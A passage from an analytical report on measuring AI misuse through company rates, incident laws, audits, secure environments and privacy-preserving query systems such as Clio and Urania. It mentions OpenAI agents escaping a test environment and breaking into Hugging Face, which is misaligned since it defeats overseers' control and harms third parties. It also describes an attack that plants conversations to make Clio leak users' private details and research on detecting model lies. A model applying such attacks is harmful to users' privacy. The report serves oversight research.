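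| The group can publish whatever it finds | The public sees only the reassuring results |

None of the existing counts of misuse meets all six. Five arrangements could get closer, and they differ mainly in who controls each step:

| Arrangement | Who defines misuse | Who draws the sample | Who can check the labels | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes rates | Company | Company | Company | Company |
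| Incident reports to government | Lawmakers | Nobody, since only incidents arrive | Regulator, in part | Government |
| Confidential audit | Auditor and company | Auditor, if the contract allows it | Auditor | Both, under the contract |
| Secure environment | Researchers | Researchers | A second reader | Researchers, after a privacy check |
| Query system that returns totals | Researchers, but the company's model applies the definition | Company | Nobody outside the company | Researchers, after the company's review |

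### Rates that companies publish

In the simplest arrangement, a company measures misuse itself and explains how. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations the company analysed from a single week contained requests that broke its election rules.

If that is a share of the whole sample, it amounts to five conversations, and sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about one in 154,000 to one in 21,000. The figure is good evidence that Claude detected very few such requests that week, but a sample of this size couldn't reliably show whether the rate had doubled by Election Day.

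The choice of denominator makes an even larger difference. About 0.51% of conversations were specifically about elections or voting, so the same requests made up about 0.4% of those, or one in 255. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting. If one in 255 of these still broke the rules, the rate across all conversations would have risen tenfold to 0.02%, even if people who asked about elections behaved no differently. The company's statement that misuse "remained rare" would fit either rate.

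Anthropic published the sample size and the shares, so readers can do these sums, but they can't check Anthropic's labels or find out what it missed. The analysis also covers only the consumer app. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on AI companies' usage reports: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations with chatbots.

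### Incident reports to government

California and New York have passed laws requiring large AI developers to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers. Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they manage severe risks.

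These duties concern "critical safety incidents", so they leave out most misuse. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that California defines the term narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk. A thousand romance scams or fake nudes would probably not qualify. The law did not require a report even when OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

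A broader reporting duty would bring in more cases but still wouldn't produce a rate of misuse. As with companies' reports of child abuse material to NCMEC, the count would depend partly on how hard each company looked. Collecting each company's monthly totals of conversations and accounts could help, but the regulator still wouldn't learn about misuse the companies missed.

### Audits inside the company

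An auditor who works inside a company can look for problems that it hasn't reported. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for such audits:

| Level | Typical length | Typical access |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents |
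| AAL-2 | Months at least | Also samples of training and testing logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and interviews with staff |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Also the internal workings of all models, and authority to examine any area of concern |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Enough knowledge of systems, hardware and management to detect active deception |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two highest levels not yet feasible.

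Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse as one of four kinds of risk, but the typical access at the first two levels (AAL-1 and AAL-2) doesn't include users' conversations. Training and testing logs only record how a company built and tested its models. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that the company has classifiers, rules and staff for dealing with misuse without learning how much misuse occurs. They also warn against auditing only a company's most visible or best-behaved product, which for misuse could mean approving the app while ignoring the API.

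How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large its own network was.

In one task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. For the larger auditor networks, going from four queries to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A misuse rate is also an average over many cases, so access to many conversations is probably more important for measuring it than access to the model's internals.

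In another task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions did no better than chance, however many queries it made. People who measure misuse from logs that a company has selected face a similar problem, because more logs selected the same way won't reveal what the company left out. They need independent data to compare the logs with, such as the number of API requests that customers paid for.

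The third task was to detect lies by language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors with the most data and access scored 0.99 on the type of lie used in training but averaged only 0.67 on new types. A misuse classifier trained on romance scams could fail in the same way on investment fraud. The first two tasks used very simple models with five inputs, so they are only a rough guide to what an audit of a real chatbot would need.

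The investigation after the Hugging Face break-in shows how a company can restrict an auditor. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, describe a trade-off between outside auditors, who may lack critical data, and internal ones, who may have a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors' independence by requiring them to disclose financial ties, making people wait before moving between a company and its auditor, and stopping companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. These rules are sensible, but an auditor with no financial ties can still be relying on incomplete data. The auditor's contract with the company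 should also let it draw its own samples and report publicly when the company refuses a request.

Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

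An audit of internal controls normally checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. It would produce a misuse rate only if those procedures included measuring one. For the new audits to show how common misuse is, the standards would have to require sampling of usage logs, including API traffic.

### Secure environments for reading logs

In a secure environment, approved researchers analyse conversations on a locked-down computer system and take away only their results. National statistics offices already let researchers use confidential records in this way. A study of romance scams could work as follows:

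1. The researchers publish their definition of a romance scam and their instructions for labelling.
2. The company makes a numbered list of every conversation in a chosen month, including API traffic. It gives an outside body a digital fingerprint of the list, which would reveal any later change.
3. The researchers draw random numbers, and the company loads the matching conversations. It marks missing ones as missing instead of replacing them.
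4. A classifier picks out likely cases. Two people independently label those and a random selection of the rest.
5. A reviewer checks the resulting tables for private details before they leave the system.

This design could meet all six conditions. Its weakest point is the list, because a fingerprint can't prove that the list was originally complete. To check this, the researchers could compare the list's length with billing records or the company's server traffic.

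It also matters who chooses the researchers. OpenAI's chief economist invited David Deming, a Harvard economist, to work on a study of internal ChatGPT data, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). Invited research can be good, but a company is unlikely to invite someone whose last report embarrassed it. Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a regulator chooses which researchers get access to non-public data.

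### Query systems that return only totals

A company can also let outsiders ask questions about conversations that they never see. The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Suppose a user asks Claude for a love letter from an invented army doctor to a widow named Ruth in Leeds. Following the steps described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the system would process the conversation like this:

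1. An AI model summarises the task without private details, perhaps as "write a romantic letter from an invented character".
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are similar.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
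5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

An analyst using Clio sees only the titles, descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations. In a test on almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. But a short summary may leave out details that matter for identifying misuse. A conversation summarized as "a romantic letter from an invented character" could be for a scam or a novel, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't determine what a user intends.

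Clio's privacy also depends on AI models following their instructions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a copy of the system on invented medical conversations. They found that an attacker who planted conversations could often get the published summaries to reveal another user's illness. Anthropic considers this kind of attack extremely difficult in practice, partly because the attacker wouldn't know when the company would draw its sample. The researchers reply that people close to a study might know.

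One of them, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped to develop an alternative. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that including any one conversation hardly changes the chance of any result. In its simplest form,

$$\Pr[\text{result with the conversation}] \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[\text{result without it}]$$

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With an ε of 0.04, including one conversation can make a result at most about 4% more likely.

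Urania provides this guarantee by adding random noise. It groups the conversations with a differentially private method, adds noise to the size of each group, and skips any group whose noisy size is too small. An AI model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the group's description from the top keywords, without access to the conversations.

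For a simple count, the usual noise stays within about 3/ε of zero 95% of the time. With an ε of 0.04, that is 75 conversations either way. A count of 2,000 scams would usually be within 4% of the truth, but a count of five would be useless. Every further question about the same conversations uses up part of the total ε. If 100 questions share an ε of 0.04 equally, the noise in each answer grows to about 7,500 conversations. (Drawing a random sample from a larger pool adds some protection of its own, so a real system may need less noise than this.)

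A system that hides whether any single conversation was in the data also hides a single request for help with a nerve agent, and no better algorithm can completely remove this limitation.

Minimum group sizes hide rare misuse even without noise. With a minimum of 50 in a sample of 250,000 conversations, no kind of misuse rarer than one in 5,000 can form its own group. The election violations Anthropic reported were ten times rarer, at about one in 50,000. A sample of 10 million conversations should contain about 200 of them, enough to form a group. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 10 million would have cost about $4,900 in 2024.

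Outsiders get a version of Clio that is less able to find rare misuse than the one Anthropic's safety staff use. For safety investigations, the staff switch off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace results to individual accounts. They also run Clio on some API traffic.

Google has applied Urania to its Nano Banana image models, which people had used to make more than 50 billion images by May 2026. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations, with a total ε of at most 0.04, without the researchers seeing any images or prompts. The study would probably have missed most requests to undress someone, regardless of the noise added for privacy, even though image models are an obvious place to look for attempts to make fake nudes. It covers marketing,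 education, product pictures, architecture and recreation, and it kept recreational groups only if they matched known social media trends.

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that year in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the company's system and each wrote their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations. Their contracts let them publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information and anything that might help people break its rules.

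The teams were studying collaboration, emotions and productivity, but some of the groups of conversations revealed misuse. Anthropic shared most of these groups, withholding details of how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers what it had changed and why. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the altered or removed groups covered between 3% and 4.3% of conversations in each study. At 4.3%, a sample of 250,000 would have nearly 11,000 such conversations, far more than many serious kinds of misuse would account for.

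In the appendix, Anthropic also warns against making strong claims about how common harms are from the size of these groups. Clio is instructed to favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour, so a group's label can sound worse than its typical conversation. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends fixed categories. For example, the question could be "Does the user want help deceiving someone for money?", with yes, no and unclear as the possible answers.

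But the researchers couldn't measure how often Claude answered such a question wrongly, because they couldn't read the conversations. They tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of volunteered chats, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories when applied to the conversations of Claude's users. In a secure environment, two outside readers could label a few thousand conversations, estimate Claude's error rates, and use those rates to correct a count from millions of conversations.

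The pilot fell short of the conditions in other ways. Anthropic drew the samples, chose outside groups it already knew, and left out API and business customers. It found the work slow and expensive, and hasn't decided how far to expand it. It plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially in future studies, which will protect users better but hide more of the rare misuse.

### Companies' reasons for withholding data

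Privacy is the most serious objection to giving outsiders access. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs, and Tucker-Ray and colleagues call images "among the most private things users upload". The strongest reply is that companies already scan conversations for misuse and let authorised staff read flagged ones, so a few vetted outsiders working under the same rules would add little risk. That argument is convincing for a study of fraud, but less so for fake nudes, where the person in the picture agreed to neither the image nor the research. Some customers have "Zero Retention" agreements, and Tamkin and colleagues exclude them from Clio, so giving outsiders access to Clio wouldn't help to measure misuse by those customers.

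Companies can also argue that publishing details would help abusers avoid detection. An overall misuse rate would not help them do that, and Anthropic's pilot showed that a company can describe what people attempted without explaining how they succeeded. Listing the misuse that classifiers miss is riskier, because abusers could exploit those gaps. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues reported that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained fictional roleplay. A company could give its current error rates to an auditor and publish them after fixing the worst gaps.

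Trade secrets are another concern. Tamkin and colleagues say that providers face pressure to withhold usage data because it could reveal information about their users to competitors. But a rate per 100,000 conversations doesn't reveal how many conversations there were, and companies publish totals when they want to, as Google did with its 50 billion images. The objection is stronger for API traffic, where a useful breakdown might expose individual customers. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors under controlled terms. An auditor could examine an AI company's customer data under similar terms and publish only the rate.

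The last objection is that the numbers would lead to unfair comparisons. A company that searches harder for misuse, or is the first to publish a rate, may look worse than its rivals. Lin and colleagues describe a similar problem with California's reports on self-driving tests, which the state never intended as a ranking because companies test different cars on different roads. Having one outside group apply the same definition to samples from several companies in the same month is the best answer.

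Even then, a cheap general chatbot might attract more scammers than an expensive coding tool with weaker safeguards. The group should therefore publish separate figures for how often users ask for help with scams and how often the model provides it. No company can arrange such a comparison alone, so it would take an agreement among companies or a regulator with the power to require the comparison.
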